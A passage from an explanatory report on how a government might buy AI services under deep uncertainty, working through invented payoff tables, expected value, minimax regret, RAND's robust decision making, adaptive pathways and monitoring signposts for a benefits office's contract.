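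The table can also be used to check what a set of scenarios leaves out. In the British set, Take-Off comes closest to gated AGI, Transformation Economy to rented AI, and Open Frontier to the open field, while Slow Burn and Augmented Growth both resemble today, extended. That leaves four combinations missing. Ben gives those four a combined probability of about 9%, so he could use the set as it is. Ana gives them 47%, and should add at least AGI with a fallback before she tests anything. She might also want to restore the closed AGI race, although it looked incoherent at first.

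This doesn't answer the objection that planners would prepare only for the most likely future. The government could reduce that danger by choosing which scenarios to test before it looks at the probabilities, then using the probabilities to find gaps and decide how much protection is worth paying for. It should also publish Ana's and Ben's columns side by side rather than average them, because the average would put gated AGI at 24%, which neither adviser believes.

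### Do scenario exercises improve decisions?

There is little evidence that scenarios change decisions. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used its scenarios and regularly ask for them, which shows demand. The health department tested its adapted versions in interviews with clinicians, regulators and people in the AI industry, but the published account doesn't mention any decision that changed as a result.

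Some experimental evidence supports using scenario exercises. In 2013 the management researchers Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported that people who completed a full scenario exercise were less influenced by how a problem was worded. But such an experiment measures judgement only at the time, and can't show whether a five-year contract turns out better because of the exercise.

Scenarios without probabilities can't be scored like forecasts, but the government could still test whether they're useful. It could give them to a randomly chosen half of its purchasing teams and compare what each half later spends on changing or leaving its AI contracts.

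## Choosing actions that hold up in several futures

The government has to sign a contract early in 2027, whether or not Ana and Ben have agreed on when AGI will arrive. It can weight each future by its probability and choose the contract that does best on average, or it can look for one that does tolerably well in every future. These two approaches sometimes lead to different contracts, even when everyone agrees on what each contract would be worth.

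### One purchase in four futures

Suppose the government has narrowed its choice to three options:

- A: a contract for one developer's closed model until 2031
- B: its own data centre and staff, running open models
- C: a mix of the two, with a clause that lets it leave the closed-model contract early

The four futures combine slow or fast AI progress with open models that trail closed ones by at most a year or by more than a year. Each score represents an option's value to the public after costs, and higher is better.

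| | Slow, open close | Slow, closed ahead | Fast, open close | Fast, closed ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: long closed contract | 40 | 70 | 50 | 90 |
| B: own open models | 80 | 50 | 85 | 20 |
| C: mix with exit clause | 65 | 60 | 70 | 65 |

These payoffs are invented, and changing them can change the answer. Option A scores only 40 in the first future because the government pays five years' rent for a model only slightly better than one it could have downloaded. Option B scores 20 in the last future because the government has bought many chips to run a model that is far behind. Option C comes second in all four futures.

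The expected value of an option is its average payoff, weighted by the probability $p_j$ of each future:

$$\mathrm{EV} = \sum_j p_j u_j$$

where $u_j$ is the option's payoff in future $j$. If the four futures have probabilities of 40%, 10%, 40% and 10%, option B is worth 0.4 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 + 0.4 × 85 + 0.1 × 20 = 73, against 66.5 for C and 52 for A. If the probabilities are 10%, 10%, 10% and 70%, A wins with 79, and B falls to 35.5.

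Ana and Ben have already given probabilities for eight combinations of AGI, concentration and open models. Adding these up gives the probabilities of the four futures, if fast progress means AGI by the end of 2031. (This is crude, because progress could be fast and still fall short of AGI.)

| | Ben | Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, open close | 67.5% | 7.5% |
| Slow, closed ahead | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| Fast, open close | 4.5% | 40.5% |
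| Fast, closed ahead | 5.5% | 49.5% |
| Expected value of A | 50 | 70 |
| Expected value of B | 70 | 52 |
| Expected value of C | 64 | 67 |

Ben would buy B and Ana would buy A. If they chose C instead, Ben would lose only 6 points and Ana less than 3, whereas each would lose about 20 by accepting the other's favourite. They could therefore both recommend C without first settling their disagreement about AGI.

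The government can also work out how likely something has to be before the best choice changes. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, whatever happens to open models, and let $p$ be the chance that closed models are ahead. The expected values are then

$$A = 45 + 35p, \qquad B = 82.5 - 47.5p, \qquad C = 67.5 - 5p$$

Option B is best if $p$ is below 35%, C is best between 35% and 56%, and A is best above that. The earlier guess of 69% for open models staying close makes $p$ 31%, so B is best by about two points. But changing one input lowered that guess to 55%, which makes $p$ 45%, and the government should then buy C. An adviser needs a defensible reason to prefer one estimate over the other before choosing between B and C on expected value.

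### Minimax regret

Regret is the difference between what an option yields in a given future and what the best option for that future would have yielded. The best payoffs in the four futures are 80, 70, 85 and 90, so the regrets are:

| | Slow, open close | Slow, closed ahead | Fast, open close | Fast, closed ahead | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | 35 | 0 | 40 |
| B | 0 | 20 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
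| C | 15 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 25 |

The minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is C. The government can use this rule without any probabilities, so it doesn't have to decide between Ana and Ben.

However, changing a single payoff can change the answer. If running two systems side by side went badly and C scored 45 instead of 65 in the last future, C's largest regret would be 45 and the rule would pick A.

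Under this rule, an option the government rejects can also change its choice among the others. Suppose a developer offers the government an exclusive deal that would be worth 110 in the last future and 10 in each of the others. The deal's largest regret is 75, so the government turns it down. But the offer raises the best payoff in the last future from 90 to 110, which raises C's largest regret to 45 and leaves A's at 40. The government would now buy A instead of C. This never happens when options are ranked by expected value, because each option's score depends only on its own payoffs.

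### Robust decision making

Four futures are too few to show all the ways a purchase can go wrong. The table leaves out the risk that a government suddenly withdraws a model, which has already happened to buyers of Claude Fable 5. Robust decision making (RDM), a method from RAND, tests a plan in hundreds or thousands of futures. A robust plan does well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of them.

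*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how a Californian water agency used the method. In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency planned to meet growing demand by using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water. It hadn't considered climate change, and two years later RAND helped it reassess the plan.

1. **Frame the choice.** The agency's managers and RAND's analysts settled what the plan was for, what else the agency could do, and what it couldn't control. They counted the plan as a failure if its cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate.
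2. **Run the plan through many futures.** A computer model calculated the plan's costs to 2030 under 200 sets of assumptions about the climate, the economy and the agency's ability to carry out the plan. It failed in about 120 of them.
3. **Find the conditions under which it fails.** The analysts varied six uncertain factors, and only one combination of three led to high costs. Rainfall had to drop by at least 10%, the amount soaking into the aquifers had to drop by at least 3%, and the changing climate had to reduce imported water more than expected. If any of these didn't happen, the plan did reasonably well.
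4. **Revise the plan and test it again.** The agency could keep the same plan but check every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and act if it was. That alone cut the failures to about 30. With more recycling and more water stored in wet years, they fell to 25.

A larger package would have removed almost all the failures but been harder to carry out, and the agency accepted some risk instead. The analysts had no good cost figures for the additions, so they could only rank the plans by difficulty, and the agency was partly guessing whether the extra safety was worth it.

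### Scenario discovery

RAND calls the search for the conditions under which a plan fails "scenario discovery". The British scenarios were written before departments tested their plans against them. In scenario discovery, analysts test a plan first and use the results to define the scenarios, each of which describes futures in which that plan fails.

A small version for the AI purchase might vary four things. AI could progress by 5, 15 or 30 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Open models could trail by 3, 6, 12 or 18 months. A foreign government might or might not withdraw the office's closed model, and there might or might not be another good developer outside that government's reach. This gives 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 48 futures.

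Suppose a purchase fails if it ever leaves the benefits office without a model within ten points of the best closed one. For option B, the result depends only on the gap between open and closed models, in points:

| Progress per year | 3-month lag | 6-month lag | 12-month lag | 18-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1.3 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 15 points | 3.8 | 7.5 | 15 (fails) | 22.5 (fails) |
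| 30 points | 7.5 | 15 (fails) | 30 (fails) | 45 (fails) |

Option B fails in 5 of these 12 cells, or 20 of the 48 futures, because each cell stands for four. A long lag does no harm if progress is slow, just as low rainfall alone didn't make the water plan fail.

The analyst wants a short description of the failures. "At least 15 points a year and a lag of at least 12 months" covers four of the five failing cells and includes no successes. "At least 15 points a year and a lag of at least 6 months" covers all five but also includes one cell where B works. A description's coverage is the share of all failures that it includes, and its density is the share of its cases that are failures. Improving one often makes the other worse. With 30 factors and thousands of futures, nobody can find a good description by eye, so a program does it. It starts with all the cases and repeatedly removes a thin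 slice, each time choosing the cut that leaves the highest proportion of failures.

Option A fails whenever the foreign government withdraws the model, which happens in 24 futures. Option C fails only if that government withdraws the model and the open model is also too far behind, which happens in 10. Revising C so that the contract also prepares the office to move to a developer in another country reduces its failures to 5.

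The method can also show that people are arguing about the wrong thing. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. In 2007 Congress had to decide whether to renew the scheme, and wanted to know if it cost taxpayers money. Lempert and colleagues report that RAND varied 17 factors over thousands of runs and found that two mattered most: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses (about twice those of 2001) and how much Congress would pay uninsured owners afterwards.

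The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury concluded that the scheme would be expensive because they had assumed that Congress would pay uninsured owners nothing. Under almost any other assumption about those payments, they would have found that it saved money. A more accurate forecast of terrorism wouldn't have revealed this, because the mistake was in what they assumed about Congress.

### The Bayesian objection

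A Bayesian, who expresses all uncertainty as probabilities, would say that these methods still assume probabilities but don't state them. A foreign government withdraws the model in half of the 48 futures only because that factor has two values. If the real chance is 5% and everything else stays equally likely, option A fails 5% of the time and option B 42%, so A is much safer than B, even though counting futures made A look like the worst option. Including a future in the table also means judging that it is likely enough to matter.

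Minimax regret can also be far too cautious. Suppose the government is 99% sure that open models will stay close, and gives the other 1% to fast progress with closed models ahead. The rule still picks C. But B is 15 points better than C in both futures where open models stay close, and 45 points worse in the last one, so its expected advantage is

$$0.99 \times 15 - 0.01 \times 45 = 14.4$$

The government would give up more than 14 points on average to protect itself against something it thinks is very unlikely. The Bayesian approach still allows for caution. If a month without benefit payments would be a catastrophe, the office should give that outcome a very low payoff, and maximizing expected value will then lead it away from options that risk it.

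The statistician Leonard Savage, who proposed minimax regret in 1951, later gave the best-known argument for the Bayesian side. He proved that anyone whose choices obey certain rules of consistency acts as if they had probabilities. An official who buys C on the figures above acts like someone who puts $p$ between 35% and 56%, even if the official has never thought about $p$.

Lempert and colleagues reply that starting from a best estimate works well when predictions are accurate and undisputed. Otherwise it tends to produce either gridlock, because people argue about the forecast and never get to the plan, or overconfidence in a plan that fails when the forecast is wrong. In RDM, analysts consider probabilities last, when they work out what someone would have to believe to prefer one option to another. For example, a member of Congress could use RAND's chart on terrorism insurance to choose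 any likelihood of a large attack and any level of compensation, and see whether the scheme saved money.

This is a good answer to the charge of hiding probabilities, as long as the analysis reports which probabilities would change the choice. It is a weaker defence of the water plan comparison, which only counted failures. Cutting failures from 120 to 25 is a big improvement only if the futures in which the revised plan prevents failure are reasonably likely. A Bayesian could also say that finding where the choice changes is ordinary sensitivity analysis, which careful forecasters have always done.

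The criticism of excessive caution applies more to minimax regret than to RDM, which doesn't require that rule. The water agency, for example, turned down the safest plan. An analyst can also look for the option that keeps regret below a tolerable level in the most futures, which puts less weight on the single worst case.

For the AI purchase, the two sides mostly disagree about how much to give up for flexibility. If the government weights Ana's and Ben's probabilities equally, the expected values are 65.5 for C, 61 for B and 60 for A. A Bayesian would therefore also buy C, but would stop if the exit clause and the second system lowered C's value by about 5 points more than the table assumes. Someone using minimax regret would keep buying C until that extra loss reached 15 points. Nobody has shown that either adviser can forecast AGI five years ahead, so equal weights are a reasonable starting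 point, and 5 points is the safer limit for the negotiators.

### Uses on AI so far

The Government Office for Science recommends a simpler kind of stress test. Officials imagine a policy in each of the office's five scenarios and ask what would help or hinder it, who would gain or lose, and what they should start, stop or change now. They give priority to actions that make sense in several scenarios. The office also suggests testing plans against shocks, such as a policy that fails unexpectedly or a trend that stops.

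Its main example is the British health department, which kept the office's framework but redefined its uncertainties. The department used "access" to mean the health system's ability to deploy AI at scale and the dependencies this would create. It broadened "adoption" to include whether using AI would build the country's own capability or lock it in to someone else's platform. The department then compared the scenarios' effects on patients, staff, care services and equity.

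The department used only the three scenarios in which AI becomes very capable, and the invented payoffs show how such a choice can affect a purchase. If all four futures count equally, C scores highest with 65, compared with 62.5 for A and 59 for B. If only the two fast futures count, A scores highest with 70, compared with 67.5 for C. A government that left out slow progress could therefore sign a long contract for a closed model without noticing that the decision depended on which scenarios it had chosen.

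The health department also treated whether Britain "builds or buys" its AI as an uncertainty. An RDM analysis begins by separating what the decision-maker controls from what it doesn't. One department can't decide national policy on its own, so this was probably the right choice for the health department. The government in the purchasing example does decide whether to build or buy, so if it copied the department's framework, it would be treating its main decision as something outside its control.

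This exercise used three written scenarios and didn't run a plan through a computer model, so it wasn't RDM. The department analysed its interviews systematically, but it used the results to improve the scenarios.

*Rebooting AI Governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues for applying the methods of decision-making under deep uncertainty to AI governance, partly because AI governance deals with a socio-technical system, in which people, organisations and technology affect one another. Analysts would use exploratory modelling, which means building a model of part of that system and running it under many assumptions to see what follows from each, without treating any run as a prediction. There seems to be no published case of a government doing this for an AI purchase.

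It would also be harder than the water plan. Hydrologists broadly agree on how rain reaches an aquifer, so RAND could vary the rainfall and mostly trust the rest of the model. AI researchers don't agree on whether more computing power will lead to AGI, and an error in that relationship would affect all ten thousand runs. The government would need several models built on different theories, and a purchase that holds up in all of them. Departments could save money by sharing one model, but then its mistakes would mislead all of them.

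### Whether anyone has shown better outcomes

Nobody appears to have shown that a government made a better AI decision by using any of these methods. The evidence from other fields is also thin, and much of it comes from the people who developed the methods. Lempert and colleagues say that RDM helped the water agency win agreement on its plan, even from customers who doubted climate change, and that the insurance analysis contributed significantly to the debate in Congress. Congress renewed the scheme, but it might have done so without the analysis.

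The analysts measured the drop from 120 failures to 25 in the same model they had used to improve the plan. The drop shows that the new plan is better if the model is right, but not that people in Southern California got cheaper or more reliable water.

In his 2025 paper on policy analysis in a fast-changing world, Lempert also writes that decision-making under deep uncertainty can repair the broken conversations between experts, decision-makers and the public. That would greatly help a government stuck between Ana and Ben, and the claim is easier to test than a five-year outcome. Researchers could give some groups of officials a forecast and others an RDM analysis of the same purchase, then see which groups reach a decision and still support it a year later.

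The water plan's analysis ran to 2030, so researchers could soon test how well the plan worked by comparing the agency's costs with those of similar agencies that kept fixed plans. One agency and one run of weather wouldn't prove much, but Lempert and colleagues report that many other water agencies have since started using RDM, which might be enough for a fair comparison.

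## Setting warning signs and revising the plan

The value of the mixed contract depends on how well the government uses its exit clause. If the government never reviews whether to use the clause, it has paid for flexibility it doesn't use, but if it leaves after the first exciting headline, it may give up a good supplier for no reason. Flood planners have a similar problem, because they must choose barriers before they know how far the sea will rise.

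### How adaptive pathways work

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, describe a way to write plans that are meant to be revised. Planners define success, choose a first action, and work out the conditions under which that action will no longer be good enough. These conditions are the action's adaptation tipping point, and the date when they arise in a given scenario is its "sell-by date". Planners then watch signposts, indicators of how the future is unfolding. When a signpost reaches a set value, called the trigger, they start the next action. They can draw all the possible sequences of actions like a metro map, with a transfer station wherever one action can replace another.

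Their example is the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh water in dry periods. They estimated that the existing plan would work for about 30 years, and that small improvements would add about ten. Raising the lake by 10 centimetres in spring would be enough until 2050–2060, and raising it by 60 centimetres would be enough until 2070–2090. A rise of 1.1 metres would last beyond 2100 but do more damage to nature and shipping. The Dutch government can keep the largest rise as an option, without committing to it now, by restricting building around the lake.

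These dates came mostly from expert judgement, and they depend on what counts as success. Newer model results suggested that the existing plan would last about 50 years instead of 30 if the country accepted a water shortage once every ten years. The government buying AI should therefore write down what "good enough" means before it chooses signposts.

London has used a similar plan for longer. The German development agency GIZ (2024) puts the lead time for a major change to the Thames flood defences at 20 to 30 years. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* says officials check indicators every five years and update the plan every ten. According to the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the first full review moved the deadline for choosing a successor to the Thames Barrier from 2050 to 2040, so that the successor can operate by 2070. The review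 also raised the planning time for some defences from 5 years to between 10 and 15. Officials caught these errors decades before they could do harm, but nobody will know for a long time whether the new dates are right.

The benefits office's first action is to use a mix of open and closed models. If the open model falls more than ten ECI points behind the best closed one, the office no longer has a real fallback, and the next action is to add a second closed supplier in another country. A ten-point gap is a lag of eight months if progress is 15 points a year, but only four months if it is 30. If open models get so close that the closed contract adds little, the mix becomes wasteful, and the next action is to use the exit clause and run open models alone.

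### Choosing six signposts

A good signpost distinguishes between possible futures early and is hard to game. In *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* (2019), Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues describe a signpost's usefulness as its relevance multiplied by how well it can be observed. The arrival of AGI would be perfectly relevant but hard to observe, because people can't agree on whether it has happened. A benchmark score is easy to observe but less relevant to casework.

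Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate change*, recommend combining signposts that track outside causes, such as sea level, with signposts that track results, such as flood damage. The first kind tends to give earlier warning, while officials find the second more convincing. The table has one of each kind for every question, with suggested trigger values.

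| Question | Signpost and source | How often | Trigger | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 80% time horizon, from METR | Irregular, several times in 2026 | 40 hours | The tasks are tidy and mostly software |
| AGI | Blind trial on 500 disputed claims, run by the office | Yearly | Caseworkers send back no more of the AI's decisions than of their colleagues' | It covers one job, and staff may recognise the AI's style |
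| Concentration | Developers within five ECI points of the leader, counted from Epoch AI's scores | Scores follow new models; the office counts quarterly | Two or fewer for two quarters | A small change in one score can change the count |
| Concentration | Acceptable offers when the office asks the market for prices | Yearly | Fewer than three, or all from one country | Strict bidding rules can put suppliers off |
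| Open models | Open-model lag, from Epoch AI's scores | The office calculates it quarterly | Under 2 months, or over 8, for two quarters | Developers may tune open models for benchmarks |
| Open models | Share of draft letters that staff accept from the best open and closed models | Every six months | The shares are within two percentage points | The letters may be too easy to show a difference |

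The count of developers is especially sensitive to small changes in scores. In late May 2026, Epoch AI's scores put at least four developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta) within five points of the top. Meta's best model scored 155.1 and OpenAI's 159.4, so one more point for OpenAI would have cut the count to three. That change would have meant almost nothing, because Epoch's margin of error for Meta's model ran from 151 to 164.

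The count and the lag also come from the same index, so if Epoch changes its method, both could move at once and look like two independent warnings. Raso and colleagues warn that overlapping signposts can create a false sense of confirmation. The office's own tests avoid this problem. They are also harder to game, as long as the office uses new letters each time, since testing a closed model means sending the letters to its developer.

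### Benchmarks at their ceiling and developers that test themselves

A benchmark becomes a poor warning sign well before any model scores 100%. On the S-shaped curve behind the ECI, an improvement that raises a score from 50% to 88% would raise a score of 95% only to about 99%, so an official watching a benchmark near its ceiling might think progress had stalled.

The office should choose a successor to a test when the best model's score reaches about 80%, then run both tests for at least two quarters to compare their scales. It should also set each trigger well below the point where the measure becomes unreliable. METR's older tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so a trigger of 40 hours on that set might never have been reached. If a measure fails before its successor is ready, the office should record the result as "at least this high" and use its own judgment to make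 the decision.

A developer that measures itself has an interest in the result, but its figures may still be the earliest available. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest starting preparations on weak signals but requiring strong ones before large investments. Under that rule, Anthropic's claim that Claude leads 26% of its research could prompt the office to bring its next trial forward, but not to cancel a contract. The contract should give an outside evaluator access to the model and require the developer to use the same definitions in every report. Officials can trust a figure more when it hurts the developer's sales, as a falling success rate would.

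### What better information is worth

Monitoring costs money, and the payoff table for the three contracts shows how much it could be worth. The value of perfect information is the average payoff of someone who knows the future before choosing, minus the best average payoff without that knowledge:

$$\mathrm{VPI} = \sum_j p_j \max_i u_{ij} - \max_i \sum_j p_j u_{ij}$$

where $u_{ij}$ is the payoff of option $i$ in future $j$. If all four futures are equally likely, a government that knew which one was coming would get 80, 70, 85 or 90, or 81.25 on average. The mixed option gives 65. Perfect information is therefore worth at most 16.25 points, and no monitoring system is worth more than that.

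Nearly all of this value comes from knowing whether open models will stay close. With only that knowledge, a government would buy its own open system if they were going to stay close and the long closed contract if not, and would still average 81.25. Knowing only whether progress would be fast or slow would raise its average by 2.5 points, to 67.5. On these invented payoffs, Ana and Ben's argument about AGI matters much less to the purchase than the open-model lag, so the office should spend most of its monitoring budget on tracking that lag.

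Real signals are imperfect. A test that correctly predicted the fate of open models 80% of the time would raise the average to 73, a gain of about half what perfect information would provide. A test that was right 56% of the time or less would be worthless, because the office would keep the mixed option whatever the result.

### False alarms and late ones

Suppose the exit clause lets the office drop the closed model once open models have lagged by less than two months for two quarters. The lag averaged four months in early 2026, so this condition is strict. It has to be, because open models are already close and the office needs evidence that they will stay close until 2031.

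If they do stay close, leaving the mix for open models alone gains 15 points on average. If they don't, it loses 27.5. Leaving is therefore worthwhile only if the office is at least

$$\frac{27.5}{27.5 + 15} \approx 65\%$$

sure that they will.

The number of quarters sets the balance between acting on a false alarm and acting too late. Suppose, for illustration, that the measured lag falls below two months in 80% of quarters if open models will stay close, and in 20% if they won't. Suppose also that the quarters are independent, the two futures are equally likely, and the gains and losses build up evenly over five years. A year of delay then loses 3 points, and a year on the wrong system loses 5.5.

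| Quarters required | False alarm within two years | Average wait if open models stay close | Average loss if a false alarm takes a year to undo | Average loss if it costs the full 27.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 4 months | 2.8 | 11.9 |
| 2 | 22% | 8 months | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 4% | 14 months | 1.9 | 2.3 |

A two-quarter rule is best if the office can return to a closed model within a year, and a three-quarter rule is better if it can't. The right to return is therefore worth negotiating along with the right to leave. False alarms would be more common in practice than in the table, because one strong open release can keep the lag low for two quarters in a row.

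The closed supplier will also know about the clause. It could launch a model just before the end of a quarter to push the lag back up, so the office should average the lag over every day of the quarter. The office should also give notice only if the letter test shows the same result, since an open developer can tune a model for benchmarks but can't see the letters.

### When the warning comes too late

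Officials have to prepare a new action before it can take effect. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) points out that public bodies adopting AI have to change their routines, organisation and data practices as well as buy the technology. If the office would need 18 months to write appeal procedures, retrain staff and settle who is responsible for a machine's mistakes, it has to start that work 18 months before it needs the results.

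Suppose it wants all this in place before AI can complete month-long tasks, or 167 hours, at 80% success. The trigger has to be

$$L_{\text{trigger}} = 167 \times 2^{-t/d}$$

where $t$ is the response time and $d$ is the doubling time, both in months. With a response time of 18 months and a doubling every four, the trigger is about 7 hours. The 40 hours in the signpost table would leave the office only eight months. Even if the horizon doubled every seven months, 40 hours would be nearly four months too late.

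The date is more worrying than the number because, on METR's fast trend, the office should have started before it signed anything. AI would reach month-long tasks in April 2028, which puts the start in October 2026. In that case, waiting for a clear signal would guarantee a late response. Haasnoot and colleagues accept that some decisions have to be made before the signal, particularly when responding takes a long time and being late does great harm.

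The office can also shorten its response time. If it drafted the procedures and trained a small team now, it would need only six months to respond, so the trigger would rise to 59 hours and the latest starting date would move to October 2027.

Some events give no warning. A quarterly count of developers, for example, would not have predicted the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) advises policymakers to keep gathering information, but also to expect abrupt changes that spread quickly through connected systems. For a sudden withdrawal, a drill is more useful than a warning sign. The office could run on its open model alone for one day each quarter to see what stops working.

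### The case for waiting

Waiting has advantages when the facts change this quickly. In a year the government can choose among better and probably cheaper models, and any chips it buys now will be a year old. *Graphical Instruments for a timely adaptation to Climate Change* notes that adapting too early brings unnecessary costs and adapting too late brings avoidable damage. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) adds that early policies can lock systems into paths that are hard to correct with later regulation, and recommends building revision and rollback into a policy from the start.

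The October 2026 starting date also depends on measuring AI with METR's tidy tasks. If the trend starts from Naam's estimate of 16 minutes on OpenAI's real work, AI could do month-long tasks in November 2029 at the earliest, and the office could wait until May 2028 to start. In that case, an office that reorganised in 2027 would have moved more than a year too soon, perhaps to suit AI that never arrives in the form it expected.

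This argument is strong for purchases that are expensive and hard to reverse, such as a larger data centre, but much weaker for preparations that take little money or effort. If writing the procedures means losing the equivalent of 1 point and being caught without them means losing 10, they are worth writing whenever the chance of needing them is above 10%. Ben gives AGI that chance by the end of 2031, and AI could take over disputed claims well before then. A better appeal procedure would also help people who lose their benefits through a clerk's mistake.
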